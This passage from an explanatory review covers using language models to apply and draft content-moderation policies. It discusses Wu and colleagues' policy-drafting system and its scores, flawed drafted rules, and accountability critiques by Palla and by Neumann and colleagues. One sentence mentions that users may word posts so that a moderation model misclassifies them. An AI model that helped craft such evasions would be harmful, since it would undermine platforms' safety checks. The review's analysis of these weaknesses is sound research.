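Two of the researchers compared the verdicts and the quoted rules in each disagreement to decide which model was right, but their agreement with each other was only fair (a kappa of 0.27 for the verdicts and 0.25 for the quotations). So some of the inconsistency comes from the policy, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

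### Policies that a model drafts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, had a model write the policy as well. Their system, Deep Policy Research, starts with one sentence, such as a definition of harassment, and repeats three steps:

1. A model looks at the current draft, decides what is missing and writes web searches to fill the gaps.
2. It reads the results and turns them into short rules, then drops the irrelevant ones and merges duplicates.
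3. It gives each rule a key phrase, groups similar phrases and writes a title and summary for each group. The resulting index shows what the next round of searches should cover.

They stopped after three rounds. In a test on harassment, the first round had already found over 74% of the final rules.

Wu and colleagues measured the quality of a policy by putting it in another model's prompt and scoring that model's verdicts. On five kinds of harmful text from OpenAI's 2022 dataset, the policies their system drafted raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.752 with a one-sentence definition to 0.792, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.810 to 0.831. OpenAI's general-purpose research agent, given the same definitions, produced policies that scored 0.776 with Llama and 0.800 with Qwen. Prompts with three harmful and three safe examples did worse than the one-sentence definition, scoring 0.707 with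 Llama and 0.741 with Qwen. In the paper's table, the one-sentence definition did slightly better than the drafted policy on sexual content with Llama and on hate with Qwen, although Wu and colleagues write that their system beat the definitions and the examples in every category.

In a harder test, Wu and colleagues used the advertising policy of Taboola, a company that places ads on websites. They replaced one section of the expert-written policy at a time with a drafted one and had GPT-4o judge the ads.

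| Section replaced | Nothing in its place | One sentence | Drafted section | Expert section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ads | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative ads | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive ads | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

The drafted section recovered 91% of the expert section's benefit for exploitative ads, 40% for offensive ads and 29% for financial claims. Wu and colleagues explain that the financial rules depend on the company's own compliance standards and exact disclaimers, which aren't on the web. The drafted section nearly matched the expert one on misleading ads, which is weak evidence of its quality because the expert section made little difference there. The samples seem to have been small, since the scores for offensive ads are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if there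 were 28 ads.

Some of the drafted rules are bad. One, derived from a news report about the pronouns sex offenders use in messages, is that sexual messages often contain fewer uses of "I" and more of "you". Another is that messages related to violence may contain idioms like "bite the bullet". A moderator who applied these rules literally would flag a lot of harmless posts. The policies raised F1 anyway, so the model applying them probably ignored such rules, or the good rules outweighed them. As with the long optimized prompts discussed earlier, a high score for the whole text doesn't mean that every sentence in it is sound.

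Three senior content reviewers rated the drafted rules from 0 to 2. Most ratings for clarity and relevance were favorable, but they didn't predict how well the rules worked. Of the four advertising sections, the one on financial claims had the highest average rating for usefulness within the company (1.69) but performed worst relative to the expert section. The reviewers agreed with each other on its rules slightly less often than expected by chance.

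### Who governs the rules

The main argument for policy-as-prompt is that it gives more people control over moderation. A small forum can write its own rule against posts about cheating and use it the same day, without collecting thousands of examples. A policy team can test a draft on old posts to see which ones it would remove. OpenAI adds that models apply long policies more consistently than people do, and that moderators would spend less time looking at disturbing material.

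Palla and colleagues worry about accountability. A wrong verdict may come from the wording of the policy, the model's interpretation or both, and the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the company that made the model can each blame the others. This is a fair concern, but the older pipeline isn't clearly better. A trained classifier's mistakes may come from the guidelines, the labels or the training, and no one can test a correction by editing a sentence.

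They also worry that platforms will start writing rules that models handle well instead of the rules their users need. A rule that depends on irony or local custom is hard to put in a prompt, so a company might replace it with a simpler one. They compare this to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines pushed local stations in very different communities toward the same mainstream content. The policy with headings and bullet points scored best in their own tests, which suggests a mild version of this pressure.

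Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation is more than applying written rules. On volunteer-moderated sites, people argue over hard cases, and those arguments change both the rules and the moderators' understanding of their community. If a model handles the cases, the volunteers lose that practice, and the rules may change to suit the model. On large platforms, specialists test a policy with moderators and, ideally, users before it takes effect, and a prompt reduces all of that work to one document written for a machine.

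They also point out that a model receives instructions from the company that built it as well as from the platform. The company's instructions take priority, so the model applies a moderation rule only as far as they allow. Users may also try to word posts so that the model misclassifies them.

Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, so it can't show how much communities lose in practice. Some communities may not have enough volunteers to discuss every case. But the measurements above support part of the argument. Verdicts can change with punctuation, and two models can apply the same policy differently.

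Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist people, because it can't take responsibility for a decision and users need someone to appeal to. Palla and colleagues propose a log that records every change to a prompt, the reason for it and the verdicts that followed. With such a log, a user whose post was removed could ask whether the rule had changed or only its wording, and a moderator could rerun the old prompt to find out.
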